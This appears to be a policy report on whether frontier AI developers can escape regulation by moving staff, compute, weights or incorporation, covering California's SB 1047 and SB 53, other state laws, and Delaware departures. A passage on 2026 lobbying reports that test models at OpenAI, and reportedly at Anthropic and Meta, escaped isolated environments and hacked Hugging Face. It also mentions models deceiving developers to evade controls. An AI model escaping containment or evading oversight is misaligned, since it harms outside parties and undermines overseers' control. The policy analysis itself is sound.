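The best-known count of AI researchers comes from MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, which tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers, 42% worked in the United States, down from 59% three years earlier, and 28% worked in China. Among the top 2%, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China. These figures are only a rough guide to who builds the leading models, because they predate the boom that followed ChatGPT and frontier developers now publish little of their work.

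Many of these people have already moved country once. Of the top-fifth researchers at American institutions, 38% took their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A developer might therefore find its staff more willing to emigrate than most workforces. But it would need visas for them and their families, and for many, moving would mean a partner leaving a job or a child changing schools.

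American visa limits give developers a reason to hire abroad. The H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, has an annual cap of 85,000 for private employers, and in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers outside the country. A company can respond by opening a foreign office and leaving its existing team in place. Google, which is based in California, has kept DeepMind's headquarters in London since it bought the company in 2014.

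A team can change employers much faster than it can change countries. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft. They would have kept their homes and colleagues. A move abroad offers neither advantage, and anyone who refused to go could join a rival in their current city. The developer might keep its weights and name but lose the people who knew how to train the next model.

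### Capital

Frontier AI needs more money than investors in most countries could supply. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute.

Much of this money reaches developers as cloud contracts. In April 2026 Anthropic signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google. It has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older Memphis data centre, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, among others. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI.

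Developers can also raise money outside the United States. SoftBank, a Japanese group, led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025, and according to Brookings, Gulf states have used their sovereign wealth to invest in AI infrastructure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five big American cloud companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so foreign money may become more important. But foreign investors can replace American shareholders more easily than they can replace a million installed chips. A laboratory that left the United States would probably still rent chips from American companies, which have to obey American law wherever their data centres are.

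### The parts that move quickly

Model weights are the easiest physical asset to move. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fills two terabytes. A connection that carries 100 gigabits a second can copy it to another continent in under three minutes.

Computing jobs can move almost as easily. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders, and Chinese companies already rent chips in other countries. Brookings points out that training can be located more freely than serving customers, because users notice the delay from a distant server and a training run has no user waiting. Large blocks of compute can also change hands quickly. In the Colossus 1 deal, some 300,000 H100-equivalents went from one developer to another by contract while the building stayed in Memphis.

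A company can change its legal seat with a shareholder vote and some filings, and it can send model weights abroad quickly. But the weights are useless without chips, and changing the legal seat doesn't relocate the staff, so both moves depend on slower ones. A developer that has already built or reserved computing capacity in several countries can switch between them at short notice, which makes its threat to move a training run more credible than one from a company with a single site.

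### Training across distant sites

A developer could rely less on any one country if it could split a training run between several. Ordinary training makes this difficult because thousands of chips each process part of the data, then must combine their results and update the model before starting the next step, and a step may take only seconds. If the two-terabyte model had to cross the 100-gigabit connection after every ten-second step, each transfer would take 160 seconds and the chips would be idle most of the time.

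In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way round this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the sites then exchange and average their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 160-second transfer would come once every 83 minutes and waste about 3% of the time. The model's quality suffers if the copies drift too far apart.

The American company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100 chips across three continents. Colossus 2 has about 13,000 times as much compute as those 112 chips. Large companies have so far spread training over shorter distances. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, calls training across several buildings and campuses a growing focus and points to Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus.

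Developers may need to train models across several sites whatever the law requires. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than any single site has today. A company that can split a run between Nebraska and Ohio has solved part of the problem of splitting one across national borders, such as between Finland and Canada.

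Distributed training would make medium-sized foreign sites more useful and let a developer drop one host country without restarting the run. But it would not increase the supply of chips, and every host government could regulate or interrupt the part of the run on its territory. It also would not get a model under the thresholds in European and American laws, which count all the operations used in training, wherever they take place.

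### Data centres in orbit

Satellites in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight and need no land or grid connection. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched one carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google plans to test its own AI chips in orbit, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

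The economics of orbital data centres are still doubtful. Google's researchers estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram, perhaps by the mid-2030s, before launching one cost about as much as the electricity for a similar data centre on the ground. Electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of a site, so free sunlight would save little. Avoiding the wait for permits and power is a stronger reason to build in orbit. But operators would have to shed heat without air or water, protect chips from radiation and do without routine repairs.

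Moving to orbit would also do little to free a developer from national law. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. Only a launching state can register a space object, so a developer has less freedom to pick a lenient country than shipowners do with flags of convenience. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The United States is always a launching state for a rocket leaving Florida, and the launch needs an American licence. American export rules can also treat the transfer of a satellite's registration to a foreign owner as an export.

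A developer could still escape some rules by training a model on a satellite. If staff in Texas trained the model in orbit and the developer kept it off servers in New York, it might fall outside New York's RAISE Act. The satellite would remain under federal jurisdiction.

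## California's frontier AI bills and the warning that companies would leave

Most leading American developers are based in California, but their largest data centres are in other states. A Californian law on frontier AI therefore has to reach them through their offices and staff, or through their customers. State Senator Scott Wiener has written two such bills. The governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 after companies and investors warned that it would drive AI businesses out of the state. He signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. Two of the companies it covers have since asked California to make it stricter.

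### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also applied to versions of these models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. Opponents often claimed that the bill covered start-ups and academics. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) calls this potentially the most widespread false claim about the bill, since only the best-funded developers could spend that much on one model.

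As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to have strong cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol before training began. The protocol had to include tests for "critical harms", such as weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, or use it internally for anything except training and evaluation. An outside auditor had to check compliance every year from 2026. Data-centre operators had to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model.

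The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The bill also directly addressed arbitrage through corporate structure, such as putting a developer's riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money. A court would have had to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would frustrate a penalty.

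Industry pressure had softened SB 1047 well before it reached the governor. The March version, analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify under penalty of perjury if they could. If they could not and an unreasonable risk remained, they could not start training. By August the legislature had dropped both provisions. At Anthropic's request, it had also removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm was imminent, which Brookings thinks greatly weakened the bill.

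### Whether moving would have helped

On 21 August 2024, a week before the final votes, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It also predicted that SB 1047 would lead California's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to leave, though it did not say that OpenAI would leave. The letter quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Californian member of Congress, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state.

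Incorporating elsewhere would not have helped a company avoid the bill, which applied regardless of where a company was incorporated. Withholding a model from Californians might have put it outside the state's jurisdiction, but the company would have lost access to roughly one in nine Americans. Moving engineers to Texas would have helped only if the bill did not apply to companies outside California.

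Wiener called the threat of an exodus a "tired argument" because the bill would cover any business that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), one of the bill's main opponents, had already told him that he was wrong, pointing out that nothing in the text required a developer to do business in California or deal with Californians. Since courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, the firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving the state.

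SB 1047 lacked the clause, as Andreessen Horowitz said, but the firm's conclusion doesn't follow for every duty. The ban on releasing a dangerous model could easily have applied to a Texas company that offered the model to Californians, since part of the release would have happened in California. A court might have been less willing to apply the duties that came before training to work done wholly in Texas. The bill was probably a market-access rule for releases, but it might have turned out to be a location rule for training. Wiener could have settled the matter by adding a sentence that made the training duties a condition of offering the model in California.

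Andreessen Horowitz also noted that Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters to other states or built major sites there. The reports it cites date from 2020 and 2021, and the headline about Hewlett Packard Enterprise's move to Houston gives lower costs and recruitment as the reasons. These cases show that Californian technology companies can move, but they provide little evidence about whether a safety law would make them do so.

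### The Encina study

The best-known forecast of an exodus is *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) by Encina Advisors, a consultancy working for the California Chamber of Commerce. It concluded that SB 1047 would cause "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries to close or move away. The published slides don't estimate how many companies, jobs or dollars the state would lose, and describe the loss as hard to quantify because the industry is so young.

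The slides do measure the size of the industry. AI start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6% of the world total. The industry category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic employed 111,259 workers in California, who earned an average wage of $215,968 and paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax. But this category covers most research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, so many of these workers did not work on AI.

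Encina could not turn such totals into a forecast without estimating the share of workers who would leave. The state would have lost about $19 million a year in income tax if 1% had moved and $930 million if half had, and the slides contain no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

Encina argues that companies would leave because the bill would create uncertainty. Start-ups could not be sure which expenses counted towards the $100 million threshold, and large developers might be unable to rule out every risk. Its source for the first point is a question-and-answer page from Andreessen Horowitz. Encina also suggests that other American states would be attractive destinations, but doesn't consider whether the bill would still apply to a company that moved to one and kept its Californian customers. The slides also misstate a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion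 as 32%, when it is 132%. The study shows how much California could lose in the worst case, but offers no evidence about how likely that was.

### Why the governor vetoed the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this might give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

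Newsom did not mention companies leaving in his veto message. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Encina's slides include the same figure, probably because both took it from the same *Forbes* list. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom's later conduct casts doubt on the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, and it reserves most of its duties for large companies. If his main objection had been that SB 1047 ignored small models, he should have objected to SB 53 as well. The difference was that SB 53 required less of developers. That suggests he cared about the burden on the industry more than he admitted in his message, and a fear of losing companies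 may have been part of it. But eight members of Congress had also asked him for a veto, and he warned in the message about curtailing innovation, which a burdensome law could do even if every company stayed. There is no direct evidence that the exit argument influenced him.

Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions. Newsom set up a working group whose leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. In the press release *What They Are Saying*, Wiener's office describes SB 53 as putting the group's recommendations into law.

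### What SB 53 requires

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a bill-tracking site's copy of the enacted text, shows how much milder the second bill is.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million the year before, counting affiliates |
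| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses the content, but must publish the plan and follow it |
| Internal use | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Developer assesses the risk and sends the state summaries, normally every three months |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the plan must explain how the developer uses outside assessors |
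| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The California State Assembly's analysis confirms that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. They only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also creates no new liability for harm that a model causes. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. Developers below the $500 million threshold have fewer duties, chiefly to publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law's civil penalties don't apply to them.

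SB 53 requires a large developer's plan to cover the risks of using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades the developer's oversight. The company must review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively. But it doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes that model available to others, and its summaries on internal use go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an assessment finds a serious danger, SB 53 allows the company to continue unless its own plan forbids it.

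Like its predecessor, SB 53 has no clause that limits it to companies doing business in California. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a large enough model. Read literally, that includes a company in Beijing with no Californian customers. In practice the attorney general would have to sue in a court with authority over the company, and an office in San Francisco or substantial sales to Californians could give a court that authority. A developer that moved its staff to Texas might escape the whistleblower protections, which are part of California's labour code, but not the duty to publish a safety plan. Andreessen Horowitz cites a 2020 ruling in which a Californian court refused to apply state labour law to a non-resident's work in other states.

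### From warnings to requests

No frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53. OpenAI's talk in 2025 of leaving arose from its corporate restructuring. The evidence is mostly indirect. Two of the biggest developers, for example, have responded to the law by lobbying to change it. A company might still have put a new office or team in another state partly because of the law without saying so. Complying with SB 53 also costs too little for the law to be a good test of how developers would respond to stricter rules.

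OpenAI published its request on 21 August 2026, two years to the day after its letter against SB 1047. It was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally had escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes a few days later. None of these incidents triggered SB 53.

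The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from what the law defines as a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, a narrow definition modelled closely on what had just happened.

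Newsom signed an executive order in September that gave a working group two months to propose ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Anthropic's response of 15 October. Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report dangers to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if catastrophic harm seemed likely soon. The court's order could stop the model's release, internal use or further development. Anthropic also wants outside auditors inside the leading companies, paid from a state-run fund that the companies contribute to. OpenAI made its recommendations five days later, supporting auditors and shutdown controls but not court orders.

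SB 1047 included annual audits, a shutdown requirement and injunctions. OpenAI now supports versions of the audits and the shutdown requirement, and Anthropic wants courts to have a power similar to the injunctions. Anthropic's position has changed less than OpenAI's, because by August 2024 it had already said that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both companies may gain from rules that also bind their rivals, and after the July incidents they had reason to look responsible. Still, their requests are hard to reconcile with a plan to leave. Court orders that paused training would also test developers' mobility much better than SB 53 has.

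### New York and Illinois

A Californian developer that moved to New York or Illinois would find similar rules there, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act followed California's SB 53, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that it fits directly with SB 53 instead of adding to a patchwork of conflicting laws. The main difference for arbitrage is that RAISE, unlike SB 53, requires a link to New York.

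Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls it the first American law to require third-party safety auditors. California had to weigh a safety law against the taxes and jobs its AI industry provides. Illinois had few frontier researchers or executives to lose, because none of the leading developers has its headquarters there. When a state has many customers but few developers, a developer that dislikes its rules can only threaten to withdraw its products, which is a much weaker threat than moving away.

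More states may follow. CSIS cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president warned them not to. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance nationally and abroad. The more states adopt similar laws, the less a developer gains by moving between them. But Texas and most other states still have no frontier-AI law.

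In 2026, the legislators who wrote the three laws also asked the leading developers to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification. The agreement would apply to a company wherever it moved, but only if the company chose to join.

### How far a state's rules can reach

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 would violate it because the bill would impose "tremendous" burdens while bringing California almost no benefit.

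The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's Proposition 12. Voters approved the law in 2018. It bans the sale of pork in the state if the breeding pigs were kept in very tight confinement. California gets nearly all its pork from other states, so the law mostly affects farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is almost always unconstitutional if its practical effect is to control conduct outside the state. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that argument.

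The producers also argued that the burden on trade between states clearly outweighed the benefit to Californians. They lost on this point too, by five votes to four, although the majority disagreed about why. Six of the nine justices accepted that courts can still strike down a law on such grounds. Andreessen Horowitz was right that this balancing test had survived, but the case is of limited help to a developer that wants to use it. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, which is a lighter burden than the rebuilding of barns at issue in the pork case.

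*Ross* doesn't give states unlimited reach. Proposition 12 applies to pork sold in California, and the Court distinguished it from a law that directly regulates transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state. California can safely apply SB 53 to a developer with offices in San Francisco, and probably to one in Texas with many Californian customers. It would probably lose if it tried to fine a Texan company that had neither offices nor many customers in California. A loss would do little damage to the law, because under SB 53, if a court rejects one application, the others stand.

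Anthropic's proposed court orders would raise harder questions. A California judge might, for example, order a San Francisco company to stop training a model in Tennessee. The company would be within California's territory, but the order would halt work in another state and delay a product for customers nationwide. The developer could argue more strongly than it can against SB 53 that the burden is excessive. California would answer that a catastrophe could kill its residents wherever the training took place, and no court has yet weighed that kind of risk against the burden of a delay.

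The pork case suggests that a safer design would be a market-access rule, which would ban the sale of a model in California until its developer has met the state's conditions, including conditions on training. *Ross* protects this form of law best, and it also makes threats to relocate least credible. However, it would not reach a company outside California that used a dangerous model only in its own research.

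## Changing the state of incorporation: OpenAI, SpaceX and the moves out of Delaware

A law like California's SB 53 applies to a developer whichever state it is incorporated in. Companies still care about the choice because it affects how easily shareholders can sue managers, and dozens have moved their incorporation out of Delaware since 2024. One of them, SpaceX, now owns the frontier developer xAI. OpenAI remains incorporated in Delaware, but in 2025 its executives reportedly discussed leaving California, where charity law gave the state power over the company that moving would not have ended.

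### What the state of incorporation governs

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company's directors, officers and shareholders. Without it, a company with shareholders in several states could face conflicting rules on how its board must behave. The doctrine covers questions such as whether directors were careful enough or a chief executive's pay was fair. It doesn't cover the company's dealings with outsiders, including its customers and anyone its products injure.

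Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with a Delaware charter and Californian researchers, releases a model despite warnings from its staff, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital in Ohio. The hospital would probably sue under Ohio law. California's attorney general could seek a penalty if Larkfield had broken its published safety plan. A shareholder who thought the directors' carelessness had cost the company money would sue them under Delaware law. Moving Larkfield's charter to Nevada beforehand would have changed only the shareholder's case.

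SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, but that doesn't protect xAI from AI laws elsewhere. According to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), SpaceX warned investors that xAI faced regulatory risk from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that California is also among the places investigating sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot, Grok.

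### OpenAI and the talk of leaving California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware, with a laboratory in California. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have received shares and run charitable projects in areas such as health and education, while the new company ran OpenAI's business.

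Former employees warned that this plan would strip the attorneys general of California and Delaware of their power to protect the public's interest in OpenAI, Fortune reported. In effect, the plan came closer to categorical arbitrage than to relocation, because OpenAI would have continued the same work under a legal category with lighter supervision. OpenAI's lawyers gave a different reason for the plan in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), writing that many potential investors had turned the company down because it could not offer them ordinary shares.

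Both attorneys general pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Their reviews continued, and a coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions still opposed the restructuring. In September the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the state stood in the way. SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California* (2025) calls this a "last-ditch" option. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that investors had made about $19 billion of funding conditional on the new structure.

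OpenAI replied that it was proud to be a Californian company and had "no plans to leave" (Hoodline, *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat*, 2025). The report and the denial could both be true, since executives can discuss leaving without planning to do it. But the evidence that OpenAI ever threatened to leave California is weak, because it consists of anonymous accounts of private conversations. The company made no such threat in public.

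### What OpenAI promised California

On 27 October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a series of commitments from the company (California Attorney General, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025).

In the memorandum, OpenAI promises to keep the nonprofit's headquarters in California and to put the new company's there too. The promise is subject to the duties that both boards owe under Delaware law, and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance OpenAI's mission. The directors could therefore move the headquarters if they concluded that staying in California harmed the mission. The memorandum sets no minimum stay and no penalty for leaving.

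OpenAI's nonprofit must notify the attorney general in writing at least 21 days before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The notice doesn't count until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum doesn't let him veto the move, but three weeks would give him time to ask a judge to stop it. OpenAI has accepted the authority of San Francisco's Superior Court over disputes about the memorandum. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, so OpenAI would still be bound by it after a move to Texas.

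The safety commitments restrict OpenAI more than the promise about its headquarters does. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced very similar conditions the next day (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

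Critics called the deal full of holes, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). One weakness is plain from the memorandum. The nonprofit is supposed to supervise the company, but only two of its directors, including the safety committee's chair, have to stay off the company's board. The same people can fill all the other seats on both boards.

The possibility of a move may have helped OpenAI in the negotiations. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Pledge to Stay in California Helped Clear Path* summarises a later *Wall Street Journal* report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had assured Bonta about two weeks earlier that the company would stay and expand in the state. That pledge reportedly helped win approval. But OpenAI had made its largest concession, nonprofit control, four months before the talk of leaving became public, and it accepted the safety conditions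 afterwards. The published terms don't show that the talk softened California's demands.

### Why a new address would not have freed OpenAI

A charity has no owners. Its directors control its assets but must use them for the purpose stated in its charter, which for OpenAI is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Members of the public can't easily sue to enforce that purpose, so the attorney general acts for them. If directors tried to give the charity's assets to investors or sell them for less than they were worth, the attorney general could sue to stop them.

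A for-profit OpenAI in Texas would still have had to account for the value of those assets. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust*, which the opposing coalition sent to Bonta in April 2025, notes that a group led by Elon Musk had bid $97.4 billion for them. The charity's assets also included control of OpenAI. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Markup (2025) that a buyer should pay at least $30 billion extra for that control.

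California's charity statute also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. If OpenAI had moved its headquarters to Austin but kept its San Francisco laboratory, it would have remained under Bonta's supervision. Even if it had left California entirely, it would have remained under Jennings's supervision because it was chartered in Delaware. Moving the charter as well would have meant transferring a charity's assets while both attorneys general were reviewing its directors' plans for them. Either could have gone to court before the move was complete, while investors were waiting for the new structure.

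OpenAI could have argued that the internal affairs doctrine left the whole matter to Delaware, though the coalition's petition had argued that the doctrine did not apply. OpenAI's lawyers mentioned the doctrine's "purported inapplicability" in a footnote but declined to argue the point while the company was cooperating with both states. The question remains unsettled for OpenAI, but winning the argument would have gained it little, because Delaware's attorney general wanted much the same as California's.

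### Tesla, SpaceX and Andreessen Horowitz

An ordinary company can change its legal seat much more easily. The recent departures from Delaware began with a dispute over Elon Musk's pay. In January 2024 a judge of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, cancelled a Tesla pay package worth $56 billion. She ruled that Musk had controlled the negotiations despite owning only 21.9% of the shares, so Tesla's directors had to prove that the deal was fair. Musk publicly told companies never to incorporate in Delaware. Tesla moved its charter to Texas that June with 63% of the vote, citing its headquarters there among its reasons. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025.

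SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in February 2024, two years before it bought xAI. xAI's business now belongs to a company incorporated in Texas, but SpaceX can't have moved to shelter a frontier developer it didn't yet own.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of SB 1047, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada in 2025. The firm's announcement, *We're Leaving Delaware, And We Think You Should Consider Leaving Too* (Ramaswamy, Hill and McKinley, 2025), blamed an "unprecedented level of subjectivity" in the Court of Chancery's decisions. The firm also objected to the cost of Delaware lawsuits and the personal risk to directors, and urged the start-ups it funds to follow.

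Other companies gave similar reasons. Jetley and Mulford found in *DExit* that the largest companies that moved most often mentioned legal exposure, clearer rules and lower fees. TripAdvisor had paid Delaware about $250,000 a year in franchise tax and expected to pay Nevada less than $2,000. Jetley and Mulford do not list AI regulation among the reasons. These moves were regulatory arbitrage, but the companies were avoiding corporate governance rules.

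Delaware's Supreme Court made it easier for companies to leave the state in February 2025. It reversed a lower court and ruled that judges should normally defer to a board's decision to move, even to a state whose law is more favorable to directors.

### What Texas and Nevada offer managers

Nevada and Texas both passed laws in 2025 that protect directors. *Is “DExit” real?*, by Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers, compares them with Delaware's. Nevada makes directors and officers liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law. When a controlling shareholder does business with the company, Nevada presumes the deal is fair if disinterested directors approved it. Texas has a similar standard of liability, and it lets companies restrict derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues managers on the company's behalf. A listed Texas company can set a minimum holding of up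 to 3% of its shares for a shareholder, or a group acting together, to bring such a suit. Texas also limits shareholders' access to company emails and text messages.

SpaceX adopted the full 3% threshold. When it listed its shares on 12 June 2026, investors valued it at $1.77 trillion, which put the threshold at about $53 billion. Fortune (2026) concluded that only Musk would probably own enough to sue, which is fair for a shareholder acting alone. But SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that shareholders may combine their holdings, so several large funds could reach 3% together, although small investors have almost no chance of doing so.

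SpaceX's bylaws also ban class actions, in which many investors sue together. They send disputes to a new Texas business court, or to private arbitration when that court has no authority. The law professor Mohsen Manesh writes in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that SpaceX could build this system only by leaving Delaware, which forbids companies to require arbitration of internal disputes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) lists several parts of the system that courts have not tested, including a class-action ban that applies even outside arbitration.

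Delaware has made its corporate law somewhat more like that of its rivals. In March 2025 it passed SB 21, which makes it harder to treat a shareholder with less than a third of the votes as a controller and narrows investors' right to inspect company records. The state had a financial reason to act quickly, since franchise tax supplies roughly 30% of its budget. But it has not matched every concession its rivals have made. For example, it bans compulsory arbitration.

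### How many companies have left

Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 listed companies worth at least $250 million that moved out of Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026. It reports five arrivals but a net loss of 27, which would require six. The count of arrivals probably omits NL Industries, which moved from New Jersey in 2026. For comparison, about 3,600 listed companies of that size have their headquarters in the United States.

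Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later* gives a higher figure of about 49, but it counts proposals to leave rather than completed moves and isn't limited to larger companies. Partners at the law firm helped write the Texas reforms, so the firm has an interest in presenting Texas as a serious rival.

Published figures for new listings differ more sharply:

| Source and period | Listings counted | Delaware's share |
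|---|---|---|
| Foley & Lardner, 2025 | "All U.S." listings, without a stated size limit | About 62% |
| Analysis Group, 2025 | US companies worth over $250 million, excluding shell companies | 77% |
| Analysis Group, first half of 2026, by number | Same | 87% |
| Analysis Group, first half of 2026, by market value | Same | 7% |

The two figures for 2025 can both be right if smaller companies choose Delaware less often. For example, if 60 of every 100 new listings were large, and 77% of the large companies and 40% of the small ones chose Delaware, its overall share would be about 62%. Foley & Lardner doesn't describe its sample well enough to confirm this explanation.

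SpaceX accounts for almost all of the difference between the two figures for 2026. If its $1.77 trillion made up nearly all of the 93% outside Delaware, the new listings were worth about $1.9 trillion in total, and Delaware's about $130 billion. Most companies going public still chose Delaware, including the AI chip maker Cerebras, so the 7% would be a poor guide to what a typical company does.

Founders and other large shareholders drove many of the departures from Delaware. Of the 16 companies that left between January 2024 and June 2025, ten had a shareholder with at least a third of the votes. A founder who controls the vote can approve a move that other investors dislike, which bears on the debate between Cary and Winter over whether states' competition for charters favours managers or investors. Michael Dell held 78% of the votes when Dell moved to Texas in June 2026. In the same week,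 the aircraft maker Archer Aviation's proposal to move there failed with 31% support. But some companies without a dominant owner, such as the freight company ArcBest, have also won approval.

### What a new charter changes for AI safety

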